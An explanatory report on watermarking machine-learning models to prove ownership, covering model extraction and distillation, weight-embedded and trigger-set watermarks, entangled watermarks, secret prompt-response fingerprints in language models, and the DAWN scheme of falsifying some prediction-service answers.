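# Watermarking machine-learning models to detect stolen copies, and why it fails when the copy is used in private

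## How models are copied and what a watermark is meant to show

A model watermark is a secret that the owner of a machine-learning model plants in it to recognise copies. The secret may be an odd behaviour, such as a fixed wrong answer to one picture. It may also be a pattern in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. The idea comes from the older practice of hiding marks in banknotes, photographs and recordings. Researchers applied it to neural networks in the late 2010s, when companies had begun to sell trained networks and access to them.

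Owners want watermarks because models are expensive to build. In *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, Asokan lists the costs of collecting data, labelling it, hiring people who know how to train a model on it, and running the training. Someone who copies the finished model avoids those costs.

Suppose a company gathers several hundred thousand photographs of birds, pays ornithologists to label them, and trains a classifier that assigns each photograph to one of a hundred species. The company sells the classifier's answers through a prediction service, or API. A customer uploads a picture, pays a fraction of a cent and gets a species name back. In this report, the company is the owner, and anyone who takes or trains a copy of the classifier without the company's permission is the copier.

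### Taking the weights, or training on the answers

The simplest way to copy the bird classifier is to take the file that holds its weights, which produces a direct copy. An employee can leak the file, an intruder can steal it, or a customer who bought the model can pass it on or resell it. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early watermarking scheme to address the last of these risks. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes how in January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner. In other cases the weights are already public and the copier breaks only the licence. The same survey describes a team that in 2024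 released a model derived from someone else's without attribution and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

The other way to copy a model doesn't require its file. For example, the copier might download fifty thousand unlabelled bird photographs, send them to the service, and train a new network on the photographs and the names the service returns. This is called model extraction, and the new network is a surrogate model. Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) point out in *DAWN* that the copier chooses the pictures, the architecture and the training procedure. The surrogate has to do the same job about as well as the original, but it need not share any of the original's weights.

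Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that copying a model could take little effort. They copied small models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. A logistic regression, in its simplest form, computes a weighted sum of the input's features, w·x + β, and converts it to a confidence p between 0 and 1. Because the services returned p with high precision, a copier could recover the weighted sum using log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each query then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are very likely enough to solve for all of them. One logistic regression on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. A decision tree on BigML, which required a different method, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies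 agreed with the originals on every test input.

When a service returned only a label, without the confidence, extracting some kinds of model took up to a hundred times more work but was still possible. Google's minimum price was then 50 cents per thousand queries, so a hundred thousand queries could cost as little as fifty dollars.

Someone copying a deep image classifier trains a new model on the original's answers and accepts an approximation, rather than solving equations for its parameters. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) tested the leading attack of the time on complex models and found limits to it, but concluded that a realistic copier could still steal them. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the literature greatly overestimates such attacks, because most of their reported success comes from data the copier already had. This objection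 has some merit, since someone with fifty thousand good bird photographs is partway to a bird classifier before sending the first query. But it concerns how much the copier gains from the owner's answers, and doesn't give the owner a way to withhold them.

With language models, people usually call the procedure distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The post describes the method as widely used and legitimate, since AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It also accuses three other laboratories of using the same technique on Claude, Anthropic's language model, without permission and in breach of the company's terms.

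### Why a prediction service cannot simply block extraction

An owner can use ordinary security to protect a model's weights from theft. Asokan lists firewalled servers, trusted hardware and computation on encrypted models. None of these helps against extraction, because the copier uses the service as the owner built it. A birdwatcher who pays to identify a photograph of a dunnock receives the answer "dunnock". A copier who uploads the same photograph receives the same answer, and the photograph and answer together make a labelled training example.

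*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) formalises this observation. In active learning, a learner picks the examples it wants a labeller to label. In extraction, the prediction service is the labeller, so methods for learning from few labels can also be used to extract a model with few queries. The paper concludes that an owner might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction, which would also give honest customers worse answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) still called the trade-off between usefulness and security critical in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*.

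An owner can also leave the answers as they are and look for suspicious customers. Atli and colleagues built a detector that distinguished the queries of the attack they studied from ordinary ones, but found that a more realistic copier could evade the known defences. Anthropic reports more success, but copiers could still collect many answers before being detected. A single prompt could look benign, and the pattern became clear only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

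*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) sorts the defences into two kinds. The owner can limit what each of the model's answers reveals, or can examine a suspected model afterwards to see whether it is a copy. Watermarking is the second kind.

### Plant, suspect, verify

To plant a mark, the bird company might collect a hundred pictures that have nothing to do with birds (a teapot, a page of sheet music, abstract swirls) and label each with a random species, so that the teapot is labelled a kingfisher. The company then trains the classifier on these pictures together with the real photographs. A large network has far more weights than it needs for naming birds, so it can memorise the hundred random labels with little effect on its other answers. The pictures and their assigned labels form the trigger set. Security researchers had long treated such hidden responses as an attack, called a "backdoor", before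 Adi and colleagues used them as a means of proof.

Next comes suspicion. The company notices a rival bird-naming service that is oddly cheap, or that makes familiar mistakes.

Verification is meant to settle whether the rival's model is a copy. Someone sends it the hundred pictures and counts how often its answer matches the assigned species. The owner could run this test but has an interest in the result, so many papers assume a judge, a trusted third party who runs it instead.

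Adi and colleagues describe a scheme as three algorithms. KeyGen produces a secret marking key and a public verification key. Mark takes a model and the marking key and returns the marked model. Verify takes both keys and a suspected model and outputs 1 or 0. In the bird example, the marking key is essentially the trigger set, and the public key is a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the contents of the set without revealing them. If the judge must see the marking key to run the test, the scheme is privately verifiable, and the owner has to trust the judge not to release it. In a publicly verifiable scheme, a protocol lets the owner convince anyone that the mark is present without handing over the key. None of the three algorithms finds suspected models, so the owner has to find one before running Verify.

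A direct copy of a model carries the watermark because the weights store the model's responses to the trigger set. A surrogate may not carry it, because a copier who sends photographs of birds and never the teapot trigger may never receive one of the odd answers. Szyller and colleagues judged the watermarks of their day ineffective against extraction because the copier trains the surrogate.

### What the test measures

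To verify a watermark, the owner works out how often an independent model, built without the owner's model or its answers, would give the same odd answers by chance. An independent bird classifier shown a teapot still has to name a bird. If it picks among its hundred species with equal probability, it will match the owner's random choice about one time in a hundred, or roughly once over the whole trigger set. Two or three matches would mean little, but sixty would be practically impossible by luck. The exact odds are calculated in the same way as for repeated tosses of a biased coin. The suspect model doesn't have to match on every picture, which matters because copying and retraining usually damage the watermark somewhat.

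Statisticians call the assumption of innocence the null hypothesis, and the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, under that assumption, the p-value. When the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, the verifier rejects the assumption. In *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, Tekgul and Asokan (2022) set the threshold for one of their tests at 5 per cent. That threshold is common in research but lax for accusations, since it would wrongly flag about one independent model in twenty.

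The p-value is only as reliable as the assumption about chance behind it. Adi and colleagues assume in their definitions that a classifier gives each label with equal probability when an input has no correct answer, but real classifiers favor some labels over others. For example, half of all bird classifiers might label a round brown teapot "wren". If the owner had assigned it that label, a match would be poor evidence of copying. Assigning labels at random protects against this, provided the owner really did so. A low p-value means that the suspect's answers would be surprising if it were not a copy, which is different from the probability that it is a copy. A failed test does not show that the suspect is not a copy, because the copier may have removed the watermark.

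### Testing the answers or the weights

The teapot test is black-box verification, which needs only the suspect model's answers. White-box verification needs the suspect model's weights and suits watermarks that the owner puts inside the model. According to *SEW* (2026), these may be in the parameters, in particular structures of the network, or in the way its neurons activate.

Access to the weights generally gives better evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains why for methods of identifying language models: the weights stay the same from one inspection to the next, while a model's outputs vary. Tekgul and Asokan found an exception in a method that marks a set of training images. Its black-box test worked on all their datasets, while its white-box test was less effective on those with few classes or few images per class.

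A copier seldom hands over the model's weights. *VertMark* (2026) notes that in real disputes the verifier can often reach the suspect model only through an API, where white-box marks are hard to use. Black-box verification doesn't need the weights, but the verifier must still be able to query the model. Tekgul and Asokan explicitly assume that the copier sells the model or its answers, so anyone who wants to run the test can become a customer. Szyller and colleagues likewise exclude copiers who keep the surrogate model for private use.

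### What a watermark has to satisfy

Papers on the subject open with a list of requirements, and the lists agree more than their vocabulary does.

| In plain words | Adi and colleagues | Szyller and colleagues | *VertMark* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays useful | functionality-preserving | utility | fidelity |
| The mark is hard to remove | unremovability | unremovability | robustness |
| Independent models pass as innocent | non-trivial ownership | reliability | reliability |
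| Nobody can forge a claim | unforgeability | non-ownership piracy | unforgeability |

Usefulness is the easiest to measure. Tekgul and Asokan, for instance, tolerate a loss of at most five percentage points of accuracy.

Removal takes more care to define, because a copier can always get rid of a mark by wrecking the model or by training a new one from scratch, and these should not count. Adi and colleagues require that if a procedure strips the mark in a certain time and leaves an accurate model, the same procedure, applied for the same time to any other model, must also produce an accurate one. If a copier needs a week to clean the stolen bird classifier, for example, a week should also have been enough to build an equally good classifier from an unrelated network, so the theft saved no time. This definition is demanding, and experiments are needed to test whether a real scheme meets it.

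The last two requirements protect people other than the owner. Non-trivial ownership means nobody can prepare a key in advance that "verifies" models they have never seen. Unforgeability means someone who knows only the public key cannot pass for the owner. In a related attack, called piracy, a copier plants a second mark in a model that already carries one, so two parties can each produce a successful test. Asokan observes that research has so far focused more on suspects who try to evade the test than on accusers who try to rig it.

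### Text watermarks and fingerprints

Text watermarks are easy to confuse with model watermarks. A text watermark is a slight statistical bias in a language model's choice of words that anyone with the key can detect. It is meant to show that a passage came from the model, while a model watermark is meant to show that another model came from it. Xu and colleagues classify methods by this purpose rather than by where the signal is, because some text watermarks are also trained into the model's weights. A text watermark can also help show that one model came from another, if the new model was trained on watermarked text and retains a trace of the bias.

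Fingerprinting relies on quirks the model already has instead of planted ones. For example, the bird classifier might call one particular blurred warbler a goldcrest. The owner lists such quirks and checks whether the suspect model shares them. This works for a model that is already on sale and doesn't reduce its accuracy. But the owner did not draw the quirks at random, so they can't readily calculate how often an independent model would share them, and two classifiers trained on similar photographs may well make similar mistakes. Tekgul and Asokan consider fingerprints more robust than watermarks but note that the owner must generate or train several reference models. Xu and colleagues, however, use "fingerprinting" for both techniques, calling natural quirks intrinsic and planted marks invasive.

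### Detection after the fact

A watermark does not prevent copying by either route. Even with a trigger set in the bird company's model, a copier can still query the model or take its file, and a marked copy names birds as well as an unmarked one. Tekgul and Asokan write that researchers proposed ownership verification as an alternative to preventing extraction, so that a surrogate could be traced back to its source once it exists. Asokan, who considers the current means of preventing or detecting extraction ineffective, classes ownership verification as deterrence. Any protection it gives depends on the copier expecting that someone will one day test the copy with the trigger pictures and be able to act on the results.

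## Marks trained into the owner's own model: from weight patterns to entangled watermarks

Researchers designed the earliest watermarks for neural networks to identify direct copies. By 2017 people were posting trained networks on public websites for others to download and adapt, and in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) expected marketplaces for them to follow, like app stores. An owner would then need a way to recognise a network that somebody had downloaded, adjusted and passed off as their own. Uchida and colleagues proposed writing a string of bits into the weights. As far as they knew, nobody had watermarked a deep network before.

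### A string of bits in the weights

Suppose the bird company wants to write 256 bits into one layer of its classifier. The layer is convolutional, meaning it slides a set of small filters across the picture. A copier can reorder the filters, and adjust the next layer to match, without changing any of the network's answers. Reordering would scramble a message that depended on the filters' order. Uchida and colleagues therefore average the filters into a single list of numbers, w, which stays the same in any order. In their main experiment the list had 576 entries.

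The owner's secret key is a table of random numbers, X, with one row for each bit and one column for each entry of w. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each entry of w by the matching number in row j and adds up the products. The bit is 0 if the sum is negative and 1 otherwise.

This procedure extracts 256 bits from any network, but the bits from an independent network are random. The owner drew the numbers in X from a bell curve centred on zero, so if the weights are unrelated to X, each sum is as likely to be positive as negative. An independent network therefore matches any one bit of the message with probability 1/2, and all 256 with probability 1/2²⁵⁶. When Uchida and colleagues read an unmarked network this way, 53 per cent of the bits were wrong.

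To make the owner's network spell the message, they changed what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises a loss E₀(w), which measures how badly the network does its job. They added a second term:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λ · E_R(w)

E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [ bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ) ]

Here bⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and yⱼ is the sum for row j after the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The number λ, set to 0.01, controls how much the message counts in training relative to the network's main task. When the owner wants a 1 and the sum is strongly positive, yⱼ is close to 1 and the bit adds almost nothing to the loss. If the sum is negative instead, the bit adds a lot to the loss, and training changes the weights to raise the sum.

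Embedding the message barely affected accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the marked network got 7.97 per cent of the test pictures wrong and an unmarked one 8.04 per cent. Large networks have many settings of the weights that work about equally well, and the extra term only has to steer training towards one that encodes the message. Editing the weights of a finished network worked much worse, because an edit strong enough for every bit to be read correctly raised the error above 10 per cent.

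A direct copy has the same w and therefore the same message. The message also survived the changes that a copier was most likely to make. Every bit was still correct after fine-tuning (further training on new data). Pruning, which shrinks a network by setting weights to zero, caused no errors when it removed 65 per cent of the layer's weights. At 80 per cent, two of the 256 bits flipped.

The scheme's main limitation is that it allows only white-box verification. Adi and colleagues added that the owner can use the key only once, because anyone who learns it can remove the message, and that the scheme did not address fraudulent claims. It also fails against extraction, because a surrogate's weights come from a separate training run that never involved X, so reading them with X gives noise.

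### A trigger set learned as a backdoor

A year later Adi and colleagues moved the mark from the model's weights to its answers, so that a verifier could test a model by querying it. Their trigger set was a hundred abstract images, each with a randomly chosen label, such as "automobile". In their CIFAR experiments they added two trigger images to every batch of a hundred ordinary pictures during training. The trained networks gave all hundred trigger images their assigned labels. An unmarked network did so for 7 per cent of them on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 1 per cent on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and none on ImageNet (a thousand classes). The marked networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within half a percentage point of the unmarked networks'.

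In their scheme, the judge first checks that every trigger label is wrong. Without this check, an accuser could submit a hundred photographs of wrens labelled "wren", and any competent bird classifier would match them and appear to be stolen. The judge then opens the owner's cryptographic commitments to confirm that the owner fixed these pictures and labels earlier. Only then does the judge query the suspect model and count the matches. The owner must have published the commitments beforehand, for instance on a time-stamped public record. Otherwise the owner could query the suspect model first and commit to its answers as the trigger labels.

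Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, give the formula for judging the count. With n trigger pictures and m classes, the probability that an independent model makes no more than E mistakes is

V = Σ C(n, i) · ((m − 1)/m)^i · (1/m)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to E

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i pictures the model gets wrong. This is the biased coin again, with a chance of 1/m of landing on the owner's label.

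Adi and colleagues assumed a copier who fine-tunes the stolen network with as much data and for as long as the owner spent training it. Networks trained on the trigger set from the start still gave nearly all of the odd answers after this fine-tuning. Networks trained on it only after their ordinary training were more fragile, and on CIFAR-100 they lost much of the mark when the copier reset the output layer and retrained all the layers.

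Adi and colleagues also adapted marked networks to a different set of pictures. A CIFAR-10 network then gave 72 of its 100 trigger answers, and an ImageNet network gave 24. By the formula, the probability of getting either result by chance is less than one in 10⁴⁸. Even 24 is strong evidence because an ImageNet network that guesses is right only once in a thousand tries. But a network adapted to new classes can no longer output the old labels, so to run this test they had to put back the original output layer, which they had saved, and a verifier who can only send queries cannot do that.

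A trigger set also depends on the network memorising individual examples. Differentially private training hinders this by limiting how much any one example can influence the model, so that the model reveals little about the people in its training data. When Szyller and Asokan combined it with a trigger set of a hundred images, the networks gave far fewer of the watermark's odd answers on all three image datasets they tried. Adjusting the settings didn't resolve the conflict, though changing the watermark's design could.

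### Why extraction leaves the mark behind

The mark usually survives fine-tuning a stolen bird classifier but not training a surrogate, even though both involve a lot of training on pictures of birds. Only fine-tuning starts from the stolen model's weights, which already carry the mark.

A direct copy starts from weights that already classify the teapot as a kingfisher. Fine-tuning on pictures of birds does little to change that, so the mark survives. A surrogate usually starts from random weights, which have no particular response to teapots, and training it on the copier's queries, which are also pictures of birds, doesn't add the mark.

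Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the same thing with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. The owner's mark is that it also answers "yes" whenever x₂ is −1, a value that never occurs in ordinary use. Write R(z) for the larger of z and 0. The owner's network computes

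R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answers "yes" if the result is positive. For ordinary inputs this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is exactly the right rule. When x₂ is −1, it comes to x₁, which is positive, and the answer is "yes" as the owner intended.

A copier who queries this network with ordinary inputs and trains a network of the same shape on the answers ends up with roughly 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, which is very close to the right rule. But the copier's network also passes its inputs through R, which turns an x₂ of −1 into 0, so the result there is at most 0.96 − 1 = −0.04. The copy therefore answers "no" and the mark is lost, though the copier did nothing to remove it and need not have known it existed. Many functions match the owner's network on every ordinary input but differ from it when x₂ is −1, and training on the ordinary answers doesn't favor the marked one.

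Real networks behave in much the same way. Jia and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and marked it with a conventional trigger, a three-by-three-pixel white square in the corner of the picture. The ordinary digits activated one set of neurons and the marked pictures activated a different, smaller set, as if the network contained two separate networks. Jia and colleagues conclude that a conventional watermark reduces accuracy so little, and is so easy to lose, because it has hardly anything to do with the network's main task.

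### Entangled watermarks

Their remedy, Entangled Watermark Embedding, trains the owner's model to use the same internal features for marked and ordinary data. The bird company would choose a source class, say wrens, and a target class, say herons. It would stamp a small white square on photographs of wrens and train the classifier to call the stamped wrens herons. Since the trigger is now a pattern instead of a fixed list of pictures, the company could make a new test picture from any photograph of a wren.

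So far this is an ordinary backdoor. Entanglement changes how the network represents the pictures internally. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space, and pictures that the layer treats as similar end up close together. With conventional training, the stamped wrens form a separate cluster from the herons, and the last layer learns to label both clusters "heron". Jia and colleagues want stamped wrens and real herons mixed in a single cluster.

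To measure the mixing they use the soft nearest neighbour loss, which other researchers had developed earlier. Take N points, some of them stamped wrens and the rest real herons. For each point xᵢ, define two sums:

Aᵢ = the sum of exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T) over all other points xⱼ in the same group as xᵢ

Bᵢ = the sum of exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / T) over all other points xₖ in either group

SNNL = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log(Aᵢ / Bᵢ)

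The exponential is close to 1 for a near neighbour and close to 0 for a distant one, and the "temperature" T sets how quickly it falls off. Aᵢ/Bᵢ is therefore the share of a point's near neighbours that belong to its own group. If the stamped wrens sit far from the herons, the share is almost 1 for every point. Its logarithm is then almost 0, and so is the loss. If the groups are equally large and thoroughly mixed, the share is about one half and the loss about 0.69. A high value means good mixing, so the owner wants to raise it. The full training loss is

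L = L_CE − κ · Σₗ SNNLₗ

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong labels. The sum runs over the layers, each with its own temperature, which is adjusted during training. Because of the minus sign, minimising L raises the mixing. κ sets how much accuracy the owner will give up for more mixing. Training alternates between several batches of ordinary pictures, for which κ is zero, and one batch that combines stamped wrens with real herons.

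The owner has to choose the stamp carefully. A horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1 makes it look like a 7, so if 7 is the target class, independent models will give the "secret" answer too. Jia and colleagues use the gradient of the mixing loss to choose where the stamp goes. They can then alter the stamped pictures slightly, alternating between steps that make an unmarked model less likely to classify them as herons and steps that make them easier for the owner's model to mix with herons.

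Entanglement should help the mark carry over to a surrogate, even though the surrogate starts from random weights and is trained without any stamped wrens. The owner's model now recognises herons partly by features that stamped wrens share, so its answers to ordinary photographs depend on those features. A surrogate that learns to reproduce the answers will tend to develop similar features, which then respond to the stamp as well. This makes inheritance likely but doesn't guarantee it. In the toy network, the neuron that encoded the mark was also active on ordinary inputs, and the mark still vanished, so experiments are needed to show whether entanglement works.

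Jia and colleagues tested entangled watermarks on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), ten spoken words (Speech Commands), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The copier in their tests had the owner's training data without the labels, and knew the architecture and that the owner used watermarks, but did not know the trigger. The copier used the owner's model to label the data, then trained a surrogate on the result. The table compares entangled marks with conventional ones. Each mark rate is the percentage of marked inputs given the target label, minus the same percentage for an unmarked model.

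| Data | Owner's accuracy, conventional mark | Owner's accuracy, entangled mark | Conventional mark in surrogate | Entangled mark in surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 | 98.9 | 0.3 | 65.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.5 | 90.3 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Speech Commands | 98.1 | 97.5 | 3.6 | 41.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 91.6 | 88.3 | 5.7 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85.8 | 85.4 | 7.8 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 54.1 | 53.9 | 8.3 | 21.6 |

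On average the surrogates gave the secret answer to 38 per cent of marked inputs, against 6 per cent with conventional marks. The paper reports an average accuracy loss of less than 0.81 percentage points relative to a model with a conventional mark. Most of that loss comes from one network, the ResNet trained on clothing, which lost more than three points. Without it the average would be about 0.3. The method also requires more computing, because the marked batches increase the amount of training data to 1.5 to 2 times as much.

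A rate of 38 per cent is far below the 100 per cent of a direct copy, but the owner only has to show that it is higher than chance, which Jia and colleagues take to be 10 per cent for ten classes. They use a t-test to check whether the difference is larger than luck would explain. When the surrogate gives the secret answer more than 23 per cent of the time, about 30 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95 per cent confidence. At 18.7 per cent, their lowest rate, the owner needs just under 100.

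These rates varied a great deal between training runs. The standard deviation was 22 points around an average of 42 for Speech Commands, and 12 around 19 for CIFAR-10. An owner has only one suspect to test, and it may show much less of the mark than the table suggests. Repeated matches are also weaker evidence here than in the scheme of Adi and colleagues, who gave every trigger picture its own random label, so that an independent model could match each one only by a separate coincidence. Here every test picture has the same stamp and the same target. If an independent model happens to label stamped wrens as herons, it will do so repeatedly, and further queries will only make the mistaken result look more certain. Jia and colleagues often found that unmarked models gave the target label much less than 10 per cent of the time, but an owner would still want to check this on several independent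 models before accusing anyone.

The method also gets weaker as networks and tasks grow. ResNets, a widely used design, add the input of each block of layers directly to its output. According to Jia and colleagues, this makes it easier for the network to keep marked and ordinary data apart. Forcing the two kinds of data together could make the network misclassify ordinary pictures of the source and target classes. For ResNets, they stamped pictures from a different collection, which did less harm. They say that scaling the method to complex tasks without a large loss of accuracy is an open problem.

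### What the surrogate inherits

In a later paper, *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues dispute the explanation for these results. They argue that marks of this kind reach surrogates because the marks damage the owner's model. On their account, training on the marked pictures shifts the boundary between the classes, so the model also misclassifies ordinary pictures near the marked ones. The copier's queries include some of those ordinary pictures, and the surrogate learns the mark from the wrong answers the copier collects.

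They support this with a deliberately crude watermark. They took unaltered pictures from one class of CIFAR-100, relabelled them as another class, and trained the model on them very often. Surrogates inherited this "mark" better than the watermark from any scheme they compared it with. In the extreme case, the owner's model classified every picture from the first class as the second. Overall accuracy fell by only about one point, because each class is only a hundredth of the test set, so average accuracy can hide the complete loss of a class.

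This shows that a mark can spread by damaging the boundary, but not that entangled marks work only that way. Except for the ResNet, which lost three points of accuracy, Jia's entangled networks lost less than one point on the ten-class tasks, far too little for them to have given up a whole class. Jia and colleagues also mapped how their networks arranged the classes and found that entanglement hardly changed the distance between the source and target classes.

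The stronger part of the criticism is that entangled watermarks made networks much easier to fool. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, and looked for a single alteration, covering less than half a per cent of the pixels, that would make a network misclassify any picture it was added to. The best alteration worked 2 per cent of the time against unmarked networks and 83 per cent of the time against entangled ones. Accuracy on clean pictures was 98.3 per cent for the unmarked networks and 95.9 per cent for the entangled ones. Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival scheme, whose trigger set consists of unusually hard pictures that the marked model learns to classify correctly, but a gap of about 80 points is hard to explain by their interest in that scheme. The weakness may not matter much in a bird classifier, but the owner of a model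 that reads road signs or screens uploads would have to take it seriously, since ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal it.

### Secret prompts and responses in language models

Owners of language models often choose to risk direct copying. A company may publish a model's weights under a licence that restricts their use, or give them to several firms that run the model for customers. It then wants to know whether an online service is running its model in breach of the terms. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) adapts the trigger set to this situation. The owner fine-tunes the model on secret pairs of a prompt (the key) and a response, and later sends the prompts to the suspect service. The paper calls these pairs fingerprints, but they are a model watermark because the owner plants them.

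Earlier schemes of this type could plant only a few hundred prompt-response pairs before problems arose. A model can memorise a prompt made of random words without much effect on anything else, but a service can detect such gibberish and refuse to answer. If the prompt is a normal sentence and the response a random word, nobody can filter it out, but the model has to learn something that conflicts with the language patterns it has already learned, and its quality dropped significantly after 256 such pairs.

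Nasery and colleagues choose responses that are unusual but still make sense. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. For a given prompt, the owner ranks the tokens by probability, sets aside the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to 80 per cent, and picks one of the next three at random for the response. One of their prompts is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role". Most writers would continue with "in", but the marked model continues with "as enzymes in the body". On average, the unmarked model gave the chosen token a probability of 1.4 per cent, so learning to prefer it required only a modest change. To limit side effects further, the researchers moved the weights part of the way back towards their original values after each training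 step and mixed text written by the original model into the training data.

They planted 24,576 pairs this way in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model with eight billion weights, without significantly lowering its average score on six standard tests. On three other models the score fell by about 5 per cent, which would take a model from 60 points to 57. That is a small loss to accept for detecting misuse, but customers who compare models by their scores would notice it.

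The pairs also had to survive fine-tuning, since firms routinely adapt an open model before offering it. After two passes over Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the model still gave the secret response to 77 per cent of 1,024 prompts. With 8,192 pairs, more than 60 per cent survived. When Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 normal sentences with random responses, using the same precautions, only 9 per cent survived. Leaving out the precautions raised the survival of their own pairs to 97 per cent, but the average test score fell from 61.1 to 58.0. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems erased fewer pairs than fine-tuning on Alpaca. Nasery and colleagues suggest that this is because the mathematics prompts resemble the secret ones less. If so, making the secret prompts look natural to hide them from a filter also makes fine-tuning more likely to erase their pairs.

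An independent model may well produce some of these responses, because they are sensible. What limits false matches is the random choice among three candidates. Whatever the independent model prefers, it cannot know which of the three the owner picked, so its chance of a match is at most one in three per prompt. With M pairs, k candidates for each response and a threshold of m matches, the probability of a false accusation is at most

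exp( −(2/M) · (m − M/k)² )

This gives 1.3 per cent for eight matches in ten pairs, and less than one in 10¹⁶ for 77 matches in a hundred pairs. The bound holds only if the owner chose at random and kept the choices secret.

Having many pairs also lets the owner test repeatedly. Sending a secret prompt to a service reveals it to the operators, who can then block it, so Nasery and colleagues assume that, in the worst case, each pair is good for only one test. At a hundred pairs per test, an owner with 24,576 pairs could run more than two hundred tests. The owner can also give each firm a version with a different selection of pairs, to find out which firm leaked the model. Firms that pool their versions could look for prompts on which the answers differ, so the owner plants each pair in a random subset of the versions, and all the colluders' versions will then share some pairs. In a simulation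 with 2,048 versions and three colluding firms, about 500 pairs per version were enough to identify a culprit almost every time.

All of these tests used copies of the weights, some of them modified. A copier who distils the model instead chooses their own prompts and has no reason to send one of the owner's secret sentences. Nasery and colleagues also did not entangle the pairs with the model's ordinary work the way Jia and colleagues did for images. To mark a distilled model, the owner would have to put the signal into the answers that the copier collects.

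## False answers planted in a prediction service: DAWN

DAWN (Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks) puts the watermark in a prediction service's answers. Szyller and colleagues designed it for classifiers. The owner trains the model without a watermark, and a program between the model and its customers then falsifies a few of the answers and records them. A copier who trains a surrogate on everything the service returned also trains it on the false answers, which a large enough network memorises. The trigger set consists of the copier's own queries that received false answers, so the copier unknowingly plants the watermark in the surrogate.

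This reversal puts the trigger pictures in the copier's training data from the start, which solves the problem that a surrogate normally never encounters them. Conventional trigger sets still have this problem. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports planting trigger sets in several kinds of classifier, including neural networks, and then extracting surrogates from them. On all four datasets, the surrogates kept competitive accuracy but matched the trigger labels no more often than chance. With DAWN, however, the owner has to choose triggers from the pictures customers send and cannot control how the copier trains the surrogate.

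### Choosing which answers to falsify

Suppose the bird company wants to falsify about one answer in 500. If it chose which answers to falsify at random each time, a copier could send every photograph twice and discard those that came back with two different names. The company has to make the same choice whenever it receives the same photograph, using a rule that nobody else can predict.

DAWN uses a keyed hash for this. The hash, HMAC with SHA-256, combines a secret key with the picture and produces 256 bits. The same picture always gives the same bits, but they look random to anyone without the key. DAWN reads the first 128 bits as a number h and falsifies the answer if

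h < r_w · 2¹²⁸

where r_w is the share of answers that the owner wants to falsify. If r_w is 0.002, this happens for about one picture in 500.

The other 128 bits determine the false answer. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 90 per cent probability of being a dunnock, 6 per cent for a house sparrow and 3 per cent for a wren. DAWN uses the bits as the key to shuffle these highest probabilities among the species. The customer might then receive 90 per cent for wren, 6 per cent for dunnock and 3 per cent for house sparrow, which looks like any other confident answer. The key is long enough to shuffle up to 34 classes, since 34 items have slightly fewer than 2¹²⁸ possible orders. Each picture gets its own shuffle, so a copier who discovers one false answer can't use it to correct the next.

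A hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so the copier has another way to look for false answers. They could send the dunnock picture and a slightly brighter version, and drop both if the names differ. To prevent this, DAWN can hash a coarse description of the picture instead of the picture itself. It takes the numbers that a middle layer of the owner's network computes for the picture (100 in one example) and replaces each with a 1 if it is above its median for the owner's training data, or a 0 if not. A small change to the picture rarely moves any of these numbers across its median, so both versions usually get the same false answer. The copier can't compute the description without the owner's network.

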